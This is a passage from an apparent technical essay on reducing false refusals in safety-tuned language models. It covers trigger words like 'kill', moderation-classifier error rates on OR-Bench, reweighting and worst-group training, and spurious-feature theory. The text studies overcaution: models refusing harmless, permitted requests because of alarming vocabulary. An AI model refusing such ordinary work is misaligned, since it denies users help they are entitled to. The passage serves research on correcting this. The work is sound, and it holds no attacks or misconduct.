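In a product of experts with an undecided main model, each correctly flagged prompt pushes the score for "refuse" up by 0.17, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. The 1,900 harmful prompts push it up by 330 in total and the 400 harmless ones push it down by 330, so the two cancel. As with any accurate prompt-only model, training then discounts harm, which is what most of the flagged prompts have in common.

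A better classifier makes this worse. The next table shows the total push from all 10,000 prompts, in both directions, as a share of the total in ordinary training.

| Source of b | Training signal left |
|---|---|
| Trigger word only | 49% |
| Moderation classifier, 80% accurate on each class | 47% |
| Moderation classifier, 95% accurate | 17% |
| Moderation classifier, 99% accurate | 4% |

The first two rows have similar totals, but the signal comes from different prompts. Under the word-only model, the 1,400 harmful prompts without the trigger word each push towards refusing by 0.85, so the main model still learns to recognize harm without the word. With the 95% classifier, half of the remaining signal comes from the 500 prompts that the classifier gets wrong, some of which may be mislabeled.

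### The score in place of a harm label

The second use suits a corpus without reliable harm labels. The developer takes the prompts that contain a trigger word and splits them by classifier score. The low-scoring prompts are candidates for the harmless group. Harmless prompts with trigger words are scarce, and worst-group training needs them as a separate group.

In the running example, 40 harmless and 600 harmful prompts contain the trigger word. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless prompts and misses 6% of the harmful ones. The candidate group then has 28 harmless and 36 harmful prompts, so 56% of it is mislabeled, although the classifier is right on 592 of the 640 prompts. Harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones 15 to 1, so even a 6% miss rate puts more harmful prompts than harmless ones in the group.

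| Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Candidate group | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 28 harmless, 36 harmful | 56% |
| 0% | 6% | 40 harmless, 36 harmful | 47% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 28 harmless, 3 harmful | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 harmless, 6 harmful | 43% |
| 4% | 16% | 38 harmless, 96 harmful | 71% |

Cutting the classifier's miss rate to 0.5% makes the group usable, but removing every false alarm barely helps. If the developer pairs every candidate with a helpful answer, the main model learns to answer the 36 harmful requests among them. Worst-group training makes this worse because it gives extra weight to groups with high loss, and a safety-tuned model has high loss on such examples.

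The error rates in the last row come from *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024). To build the benchmark, they had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and kept those that at least two of three large models judged safe. Compared with expert labels, this vote rejected 4% of the safe prompts and let through 16% of the toxic ones. They calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic, the vote would reduce that share to 1.8%. In the running example, where most prompts are harmful, the same vote leaves a group in which 71% of the prompts are mislabeled. A developer should therefore look for candidates where most uses of the word are harmless, such as programming forums for "kill", rather than in a safety corpus.

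Existing responses can help a little. In the variant of the example where an earlier model falsely refused 30 of the 40 harmless prompts, about seven candidates would have answers, and all seven would be harmless. The other 21 harmless candidates and the 36 harmful ones would all have refusals. The falsely refused prompts, which matter most, would therefore still need human review.

### How six classifiers compare

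Tasawong and colleagues ran six classifiers on six benchmarks, using 0.5 as the threshold for labeling a prompt harmful. The table shows their results on OR-Bench, with harmless prompts taken from its hard subset, and the averages over all six benchmarks. The two columns of counts are estimates based on the reported rates and the 683 harmful OR-Bench prompts.

| Classifier | OR-Bench recall | OR-Bench precision | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Average recall | Average precision |
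|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.7% | 52.7% | 275 | 370 | 66.2% | 73.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 81.8% | 72.5% | 124 | 210 | 74.1% | 82.9% |
| Aegis-Permissive 7B | 89.9% | 43.6% | 69 | 790 | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| Aegis-Defensive 7B | 98.0% | 38.6% | 14 | 1,070 | 90.1% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.2% | 39.9% | 5 | 1,020 | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 94.2% | 46.1% | 40 | 750 | 86.3% | 74.7% |

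WildGuard catches almost every harmful prompt in OR-Bench, but about three in five of the prompts it flags are harmless. LlamaGuard-3 flags a fifth as many harmless prompts but misses about 25 times as many harmful ones. No classifier in the table would produce a candidate group that is both large and clean.

Newer classifiers show the same split. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 82.2% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 10.6%, but its F1 score for detecting harmful English prompts was 75.8, compared with 89.9 for Qwen3Guard. Their own 4-billion-parameter classifier reportedly flagged 7.2% with an F1 of 88.9. That would be a large improvement, but they work for the company that makes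 it, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Some of the apparent false alarms on the hard subset may be correct. If 1.8% of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts are toxic, it contains 1,440 toxic prompts, more than the roughly 1,000 prompts in the hard subset. Cui and colleagues chose the hard subset from prompts that several leading models refused, which would tend to select toxic ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in other benchmarks, where some prompts labelled safe ask about covert poisoning or lethal methods.

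Error rates also vary between tests. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, WildGuard mostly missed harmful content and the ShieldGemma models mostly flagged safe content, the reverse of the pattern in the table above. A developer therefore has to estimate both of the example's rates (30% and 6%) on prompts from the corpus itself rather than take them from a published benchmark.

### Why the errors fall on trigger-word prompts

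A classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on prompts with trigger words, because the classifier and the safety-tuned main model learned from similar data and can rely on the same shortcut. When they do, the classifier tends to flag the harmless prompts that the main model falsely refuses, which removes them from the candidate group. The harmless prompts that remain are the easy ones, which the main model may already answer.

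The errors of individual classifiers fit this explanation. GLiGuard wrongly flagged prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" in a harmless or figurative sense. In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of another classifier blocked 3.7 to 5.1% of ordinary harmless text queries but 6.1 to 15.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench.

The shortcut can also reduce misses, because harmful prompts with the trigger word are easy to flag. The fourth row of the contamination table shows this case, with 80% false flags and 1% misses. The group contains fewer harmful prompts, but only eight of the 40 harmless ones remain.

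Good results on XSTest are weak evidence that a classifier has avoided the shortcut. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuard's data that wrongly flags only 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The paper calls this an out-of-domain test, but WildGuard's data includes harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's ten prompt types. The classifier may have learned those types without learning to handle trigger words in general.

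### Combining classifiers

One remedy is to accept a prompt as harmless only if several classifiers agree. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and requests, replaced majority voting with five levels because its three classifiers disagreed so often. The clear "safe" and "unsafe" levels require a unanimous verdict, and the three levels in between record disagreement. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar rule for relabelling nine safety datasets. Three language models agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories for 20,133 samples, and human experts decided the rest.

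Classifiers with similar training data make similar errors, so combining classifiers from different developers, with different training data, is more useful than combining several sizes of the same model. If three classifiers each had the 30% and 6% error rates and made their errors independently, all three would clear about 14 of the 40 harmless prompts and practically none of the 600 harmful ones. If 2% of the harmful prompts got past all three, the cleared group would contain 12 harmful prompts, which would make up between 30 and 46% of it, depending on how much the classifiers' false alarms overlap.

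The answer to a prompt can also help show whether the prompt is harmful. Cui and colleagues noticed that their moderators were oversensitive to certain keywords, so they had a Mistral model without safety moderation answer the flagged prompts and kept the prompts whose answers the moderators rated safe. An answer about Python processes contains few signs of violence, even if the question contains the word "kill". *Safe responses matter* (2026) applies a related idea to questions with images. Its classifier uses the answer as well and kept both kinds of error below 10% on its main test set, though it did worse on unfamiliar data. This approach can miss harmful requests, because a model may give a harmless answer if it misunderstands the request or lacks the knowledge to help.

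### A separate threshold for each word

If the word "kill" raises the score of every prompt that contains it, a threshold of 0.5 is too strict for those prompts. A developer could label a sample of prompts for each trigger word and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate for that word. The right setting can also vary by benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode.

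A higher threshold recovers more harmless prompts but also includes more harmful ones. The group's error rate stays at or below 10% only if no more than about three of the 600 harmful prompts fall below the threshold. A sample of 200 harmful prompts would contain one such case on average, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

Overconfidence limits the method further. Tasawong and colleagues found that WildGuard is extremely confident in both its correct and incorrect verdicts, so moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.8 changes few of them. Using the difference between the two labels' raw scores avoids rounding at the extremes, but it can't separate a harmless prompt from a harmful one with the same score.

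### Controlling for the score

A regression uses the score without dividing the prompts into groups. The developer records whether the tuned model refuses each prompt and fits

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · word

where "word" is 1 if the trigger word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A large β₂ means that the model refuses prompts with the word more often than others with the same harm score. The result is neither a set of groups nor a value for b, but it can show which words are worth correcting.

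*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a regression of this type in which prompts were labeled harmful or harmless by their source instead of by a classifier's score. The 480 prompts were divided equally among harmful and harmless ones with and without alarming vocabulary. The coefficients were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming vocabulary, so alarming vocabulary multiplied the odds of refusal by about nine. The harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary came from XSTest and those without it from Alpaca, so other differences between the two sources may account for part of the effect.

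Replacing the harm label with a moderation score can bias β₂ in either direction. If the trigger word itself raises the score, the regression attributes part of the word's effect to harm, and β₂ is too small. If the classifier misses harm in prompts that contain the word, the regression attributes justified refusals to the word, and β₂ is too large. A sample with human harm labels would show which error is larger for a given word.

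## Defining groups by trigger word, harm and harm category

The choice of groups determines which errors worst-group training can correct. If a few falsely refused prompts share a group with thousands of easy ones, the group's average loss stays low and training does almost nothing to correct the refusals.

### The precedent in language inference

For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups by combining each of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. This gain depended on stopping after three passes through the data instead of 20. Stronger penalties on large parameters, which worked for photographs, didn't help the language model.

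Later results suggest that group labels matter a lot here. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. In its hardest setting, the methods had no group labels for training, for deciding when to stop or for choosing other hyperparameters. Standard training reached 66.4% accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group, and no other method in the main results got above 66.8%. Worst-group training, which could only use the class labels as groups, reached 64.1%.

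More recent methods that do use group labels have a less certain advantage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that discourages the classifier from using differences between groups with the same label. The paper reports 91.2% accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs, compared with 78.6% for worst-group training. But the 78.6% comes from an earlier benchmark, and Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for worst-group training. On celebrity photographs, the new method leads by about 2.5 points whichever of the two sources is used for comparison.

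### Identity mentions and toxicity

CivilComments, a collection of online comments, is closer to the refusal problem. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on data that differs from their training data, records whether each comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Toxic comments mention these identities more often, so a classifier can learn to flag harmless comments because they mention one.

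Crossing the eight identities with toxicity gives 16 groups, but they overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Worst-group training isn't designed for overlapping groups, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, and measures accuracy on all 16. Accuracy in the worst of the 16 rose from 57.4% to 69.9%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.9%. Liu and colleagues add that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well, so the identity labels may have contributed little. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on groups defined only by toxicity and whether a comment mentions "Black", and also evaluates on all 16 groups.

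Requests overlap in the same way, since one prompt can contain both "kill" and "shoot". When the list has hundreds of trigger words, it is more practical to use a single attribute for whether a prompt contains any of them. However, this can hide a problem with one word. If 38 of the 40 harmless trigger-word prompts contain "shoot" and the other two contain "kill", a model that refuses only the two "kill" prompts is still 95% accurate in that group. A developer should train on the merged group but check accuracy for each common trigger word.

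### The four refusal groups

In the running example, equal group weighting gives each of the four combinations of trigger word and harm label a quarter of the total weight. If the total stays at 10,000, each of the 40 harmless prompts with the trigger word gets a weight of 2,500/40, or 62.5.

| Group | Prompts | Weight per prompt, equal groups | Weight per prompt, 1 − b(y) | Share of total weight, 1 − b(y) |
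|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word present, harmful | 600 | 4.17 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Word present, harmless | 40 | 62.5 | 0.94 | 1.5% |
| Word absent, harmful | 1,400 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 48.5% |
| Word absent, harmless | 7,960 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 48.5% |

Like Clark and colleagues' reweighting by 1 − b(y), equal group weighting removes the association between the word and the label and makes refusals half of the total weight. Their reweighting, with 37.5 on each side, leaves the trigger-word prompts at 3% of the total weight, while equal group weighting raises them to 50%. Equal group weighting is therefore a much stronger correction, but it makes a quarter of the training signal depend on 40 prompts.

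Worst-group training adjusts these weights as the model trains. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm samples the groups equally often. After each sample, it multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then scales the model update by the sampled group's weight. Suppose the harmless trigger-word group has a loss of 2.0, the other three have 0.2, and η is 0.1. If these losses stay constant for ten samples from each group, the first group's weight rises from 25% to 67%.

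Harmful prompts with the trigger word also form a group, so worst-group training gives them more weight if their loss becomes the highest. This helps because a product of experts can lose accuracy on those prompts. Fixed weights can't always produce the same result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights does when the loss is convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses. For the non-convex case, the researchers give a counterexample with two data points, in which worst-group training reaches a maximum loss of 0.6, whereas every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

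### Harm categories as groups

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of harm that a classifier or dataset distinguishes. Published taxonomies vary widely in detail. The moderation classifier Qwen3Guard uses nine categories, while HaloGuard's training data covers 2,940 subcategories. Harm categories don't separate the prompts that matter for false refusals, though they look convenient as groups because the labels often exist already.

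If the running example covers ten topics and every kind of prompt is spread evenly across them, each topic has 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. In each topic, the trigger word occurs in 60 of the harmful prompts and four of the harmless ones. The next table is for a model that refuses all 40 harmless prompts with the word across the ten topics and makes no other errors.

| Basis for the groups | Number of groups | Group containing false refusals | Error rate in that group |
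|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category, with all harmless prompts in one extra group | 11 | 8,000 harmless prompts | 0.5% |
| Topic | 10 | 1,000 mixed prompts | 0.4% |
| Topic and harm | 20 | 800 harmless prompts | 0.5% |
| Trigger word and harm | 4 | 40 harmless prompts | 100% |
| Trigger word, harm and topic | 40 | 4 harmless prompts | 100% |

The first design is the most natural one, since a moderation classifier usually gives categories only to unsafe prompts. It is also the most dangerous, because 10 of its 11 groups contain only refusals. A model can reduce the loss on those 10 groups to zero by refusing everything, so comparing them doesn't teach it when to answer. With equal weights, refusals would make up 91% of the training signal, compared with 20% in ordinary training.

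Grouping by topic avoids this, because each group contains both harmful and harmless prompts. But the same mixing hides the false refusals in a large group with a low error rate. Grouping by both topic and harm doesn't help either when the trigger word causes the refusals. It would help if the topic were the shortcut. For example, if a model refused biology questions regardless of their wording, the group of harmless biology questions would have a high error rate.

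The last design isolates the false refusals in every topic, but each topic has only four. If prompts are spread evenly, equal weighting again gives each of these four a weight of 62.5. Real prompts are less evenly spread, and if a topic had only one harmless trigger-word prompt, that prompt would get a weight of 250. A finer taxonomy makes this problem far worse, because dividing 10,000 prompts among 2,940 subcategories leaves an average of about 3.4 in each, even before splitting them by trigger word.

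The C/√n adjustment for small groups also gives too much weight to the smallest ones. With C = 2, which Sagawa and colleagues found best on the bird photographs, it adds 1.0 to the loss of a group of four prompts and 0.07 to that of a group of 796. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, so training would favour a tiny group that the model has already learned perfectly over a large group where it is guessing.

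Extra attributes do less damage when there is plenty of data. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender, the real shortcut, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Crossing all five with hair colour made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training. The experiment can't show whether the imperfect attribute or the extra groups caused the loss, because it introduced both at once. The dataset has an average of 2,500 photographs per group, ten times the average for the 40 cells here.

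For a corpus like the running example, it is better to train on four groups and use harm categories only for evaluation. The test set then needs enough harmless prompts with trigger words in each category to measure an error rate.

### Overfitting in small groups

Over three passes through the corpus, a training program that samples the four groups equally would draw each harmless trigger-word prompt about 188 times and each ordinary harmless prompt about once. A large language model can easily memorise 40 prompts repeated that often.

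LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed a similar effect when they balanced the classes, either by sampling the rarer class more often or by increasing its weight in the loss. On CivilComments and the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy then collapsed during long training runs and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfitted the smallest group within the rarer class. Stopping training at a well-chosen earlier point seemed to prevent the collapse.

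Balancing the classes by deleting examples from the larger one avoids this repetition. It worked well on the celebrity photographs but lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs, where the larger class contained a small group that lost many of its examples. In the running example, randomly cutting the 8,000 harmless prompts to 2,000 would likewise leave only about ten of the 40 that contain the trigger word. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that deletes part of the larger class and corrects the remaining imbalance by sampling. Since a program can find trigger words, a developer can do better by deleting only harmless prompts without them.

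Another remedy is to train most of the network on one part of the data and retrain the final classification layer on another, as Nguyen (2022) does in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. Yang and colleagues found that retraining the final layer worked best on average, though on MultiNLI it was no better than standard training. Using this method for refusals would require a separate refuse-or-answer layer, and an even split would leave only 20 harmless trigger-word prompts for each stage.

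The validation data also needs the same four groups as the training data, because it is used to decide when to stop training. Without group labels, Yang and colleagues got good results by choosing the version of the model with the highest accuracy in its worst class. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was then an average of 3.2 points below the best possible choice, compared with 13.7 points when choosing by overall accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy would fail in the running example, because a model that refuses all 40 harmless trigger-word prompts can still be 99.5% accurate on harmless prompts.

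### Wrong group labels

An error in the trigger attribute puts a prompt in the wrong group but, unlike an error in the harm label, leaves its training target unchanged. For example, a careless text search for "kill" also finds "skill". If 80 harmless prompts about skills join the group of 40 real trigger-word prompts, equal weighting gives each real one a weight of 20.8 instead of 62.5. If the model refuses all 40 and answers the other 80, the group's error rate is 33% instead of 100%. Training still corrects the false refusals, but less strongly.

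Leaving a trigger word off the list does more harm. Harmless prompts containing that word go into the large group of harmless prompts without a trigger, where they hardly affect the average loss and no setting of the group weights can single them out.

An error in the harm label changes both a prompt's group and its training target. If annotators wrongly mark just 1% of the harmful trigger-word prompts as harmless, six of them join the 40 harmless ones, and the model is trained to answer them. These six prompts have 0.06% of the total weight in ordinary training. Equal group weighting raises their share to 3.3%, because each prompt in the group of 46 gets a weight of about 54.

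Worst-group training is even more sensitive to such errors. If a model gives the truly correct decision a probability of 0.95 on every prompt, its average loss is 0.05 in a clean group but 0.44 in the group with six wrong labels. The mislabeled group would therefore keep gaining weight although the model already handles it correctly, and training would push the model to answer the six harmful requests. Moderation classifiers can have error rates far above 1% in this group, so people should check its harm labels by hand.

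The reverse error is less dangerous. If annotators mark ten of the 40 harmless prompts as harmful, those ten make up under 2% of the harmful trigger-word prompts and have little influence there. The main loss is that only 30 examples of harmless use remain.

### Groups inferred from a first model's errors

Just Train Twice looks for the neglected examples without using group labels for the training data. It has two stages.

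1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model from the start, counting each of those examples several times.

As with the briefly trained weak learners, the first model's errors should include many examples that contradict the shortcut. In MultiNLI, the error set contained 67% of the worst group's examples, but these made up only 2.2% of the errors, about twice the group's share of the training data. In CivilComments, the error set contained 97% of the worst group's examples, which made up 7.8% of the errors.

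The next table compares the results with those of other methods. One of these, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for the biased model.

| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
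| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Worst-group training with group labels | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice achieved about half the gain of worst-group training and lost more average accuracy. All the methods still used group labels in the validation data to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice's accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, where the validation data had no group labels either, its worst-group accuracy was 65.1% on MultiNLI and 51.0% on CivilComments, both lower than with standard training.

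In the running example, the method's effect depends on how much the first model has learned. If it has learned only the trigger word, it gets 1,440 prompts wrong, and 1,400 of these are harmful prompts without the word. Counting each error 20 times would then make refusals 77% of the total weight, which would probably increase false refusals.

A better first model might miss only 140 of those harmful prompts and still refuse all 40 harmless ones with the word. Counting each of its 180 errors 20 times gives the harmless trigger-word prompts a total weight of 800 and the harmful ones 600. Refusals would make up 43% of the weight when the word is present and 34% when it is absent, compared with 94% and 15% in the original corpus. The word would then be a weak predictor of the label. With still more training, the first model could memorise all the examples, leaving the error set empty.

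Mislabelled prompts are also a risk, as they are in reweighting. If 1% of all the labels in the example were wrong, the set would contain about 100 mislabelled prompts in addition to the 180 real errors, so more than a third of it would be mislabelled. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that if the first stage of such a method produces inaccurate groups, the second stage can fail.

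Later methods infer the groups in other ways. Park and colleagues describe GIC, a 2024 method that uses the association between the shortcut and the label to improve the inferred groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses estimates of the model's uncertainty in place of group labels. Inferring groups has limited benefit for trigger words, because a text search already identifies which prompts contain them. Harm is harder to label, and when the first model makes an error, we can't tell from the error alone whether the model or the label is wrong. Inferred groups are more useful for finding unlisted shortcuts, for example by having people read the harmless prompts in the error set.

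### Groups made from versions of one request

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, the closest published work on refusals, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) define groups differently. They study tuning data in which harmful requests are disguised, for example as role-play or translation. If only harmful requests take these forms, a model can learn to refuse because of the form. They therefore put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven forms, which fills all 14 combinations of form and harm. Each group contains all versions of one request, so it has a single correct decision.

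Their first method is ordinary fine-tuning on this data. The second adds two terms to the loss, both based on a score s for each version:

s = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of an answer token

The method computes the score s at the point where the response begins to refuse or answer, and it adds two terms. The first is the variance of s across three versions of a request, which penalises decisions that depend on the request's form. The second pushes the average score above a margin for harmful requests and below the negative of that margin for harmless ones. Without the second term, a model could satisfy the first by refusing everything.

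The table gives refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful requests are reworded prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones come from OR-Bench's hard subset and XSTest.

| Training | Harmful requests | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this tuning | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Plain refusal tuning | 36.0% | 78.9% | 14.4% |
| All forms crossed with harm | 63.6% | 69.7% | 20.0% |
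| The same, with the two group terms | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |

Including examples of every combination of form and harm did little by itself to reduce false refusals. A likely reason is that the harmless requests came from Alpaca, where alarming words are rare. Form no longer predicted the label, but vocabulary still could, because groups built to remove one shortcut don't remove the others.

The two group terms greatly improved results on OR-Bench, but not consistently. False refusals on XSTest were still higher than before tuning. With the same harmful training data, OR-Bench refusals rose from 30.9% to 38.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 12 points for Mistral-7B, although both models refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest prompts.

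The same loss could target trigger words directly if each group contained versions of a request with and without the word, such as "kill a Python process" and "stop a Python process". The variance term would then penalise the effect of the word itself. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and it would only work where the rewording preserves the meaning.

### When a cell needs new prompts

Reweighting has no effect on a group with no training examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes such missing groups as the extreme case of a misleading correlation. Yang and colleagues tested balanced sampling and reweighting on datasets where the test data contained attributes that never occurred in training. Neither method improved on standard training, and the average worst-group accuracy was 0.4 points lower. If a trigger word occurs only in harmful prompts, someone has to write harmless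 prompts that contain it.

A group with only a few examples can be almost as bad as an empty one. Four prompts can't fill both a training and a validation group, and each error in a group of four changes its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Even 40 prompts may be too uniform. If they are all about Python processes, giving them extra weight teaches the model that "kill" is harmless in programming, but doesn't teach it that the word is also harmless in a question about garden weeds.

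An experiment with Just Train Twice suggests that an example's group matters more than the particular example. On the bird photographs, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. A developer can therefore fill a cell with newly written prompts, as long as they cover the ways people use the word. Ten cells have four harmless trigger-word prompts each, and raising each cell to 40 would take 360 new prompts. Removing the word's association with refusal through new data alone would take roughly 3,370. Fewer are needed here because the group weights counter the rest of the association.

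## Measuring how far a trigger word is a valid sign of harm

Reweighting, the product of experts and equal group weights all aim to make a trigger word useless for predicting the label. This suits "Share", the opening word that set off refusals in the image dataset, because it has nothing to do with harm, but it is too strict for "kill", because requests that mention killing are harmful more often than others. Zhou and colleagues lost about four points of accuracy by debiasing against swear words, and subtracting the influence of vocabulary lowered WildGuard's recall along with its false alarms. A developer therefore has to work out how much of a word's influence to keep.

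### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a word w bears on a label y:

necessity = P(label changes if another word replaces w | w present, label is y)

sufficiency = P(label becomes y if someone inserts w | w absent, label is not y)

Necessity and sufficiency are both averages over contexts, and the replacement is a random word that fits the sentence. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because replacing it doesn't change the opinion. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction between two sentences, but adding it to a sentence doesn't reliably create one. Joshi and colleagues consider a word more spurious the less sufficient it is. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word.

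The word "share" is like the director's name, while "kill" is closer to "not". Replacing "kill" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" usually makes the question harmless, but "How do I stop a Python process?" stays harmless if "kill" replaces "stop". How necessary the word is also varies between harmful requests. In "How do I kill my neighbour with arsenic?", most words that could replace "kill" would leave the request just as harmful.

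To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples, then judged the new labels themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had added to the data. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7, but enough to distinguish both from 0. The same test would work for trigger words, with people judging whether each altered request is still harmful.

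These definitions concern the true label. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, apply the same two ideas to a classifier's verdicts. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a verdict of hate speech, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it should not be sufficient. To measure sufficiency, they keep the word, have a language model rewrite other parts of the sentence, and count how often the verdict stays the same. They trained the language model only on neutral text, because otherwise it might write hateful sentences around "women", which a good classifier would flag too.

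They found that different values of the sufficiency and necessity scores go with different kinds of false positive. They had expected high sufficiency to predict errors on harmless mentions of a group, and low necessity to predict errors on abuse aimed at other targets, such as cauliflower.

Masking methods help find trigger words, but they test only whether a word is necessary for a refusal. If hiding "kill" weakens the refusal of a harmful request, the model may be right to depend on the word. To test whether the word is sufficient to cause a refusal, a developer has to keep "kill" and replace the text around it with something harmless.

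### Informativeness and invariance

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A word is informative if knowing only that word changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if changing that word, with the rest of the text held fixed, never changes the label.

He uses an artificial grammar to show that neither property determines the other. Its sentences resemble "the pizza was delicious", with a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, even though swapping it for "sushi" would not change the sentiment. Suppose instead that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either reverses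 it.

| | Harm never depends on the word | Harm can depend on the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word predicts the label | "Share" in the image data | "kill" in the running example |
| The word doesn't predict the label | "Share" once enough safe questions begin with it | "kill" after reweighting |

Eisenstein thinks debiasing is most productive for words like the one in the top left cell, but many trigger words are in the top right. We can find a word's row by counting words in a corpus, but to find its column we have to judge what requests mean. *Identifying Spurious Correlations* offers some help with that judgement.

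*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a classifier that learns from 200 to 300 hand-labelled words to tell spurious words from genuine ones. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on sentiment and toxicity data, where guessing gives 0.5. That is good enough to rank a long list of words for review, but a single label per word can't account for "kill" being harmless in one request and a decisive sign of harm in another.

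Gardner and colleagues rejected the distinction between valid and spurious signs in 2021, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language task because context can reverse the effect of any word. Eisenstein replies that a dataset would need an exact balance to remove all such correlations. Removing them requires three separate conditions even in his small grammar, and a larger grammar would require more. Joshi and colleagues add that a model should depend on a necessary word, and they cite later work showing that balancing one feature can unbalance others. In a refusal corpus, for example, adding harmless uses of "kill" that all come from programming would make "Python" a sign of safety.

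Gardner and colleagues still have a point about changing conditions. Eisenstein himself expects word frequencies to vary between settings more than word meanings do, so a model that has learned the frequencies of one corpus may do badly elsewhere.

### What balancing leaves behind

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether balanced data makes a model treat examples with and without a feature alike. Using sentence pairs from MultiNLI, they balanced the labels separately among pairs with the feature and pairs without it, then trained on one group and tested on the other. For the planted punctuation mark, accuracy was similar in both groups. For word overlap, a model trained on pairs with many shared words did poorly on pairs with few. Overlap had not predicted the label in training, but the two groups require different knowledge.

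The same is likely for refusals, which is another reason to vary the harmless examples of a trigger word.

Erasing the feature is worse than balancing it. Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly removes a feature from a model's internal representation. Accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut fell sharply once the method had largely removed word overlap, but removing the punctuation mark did little damage. Erasing "kill" from a refusal model could similarly leave it unable to interpret "kill my neighbour" correctly.

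They then measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from a trained model's internal representation. Higher scores in the next table mean the feature was easier to recover.

| Training | Word overlap | Planted punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
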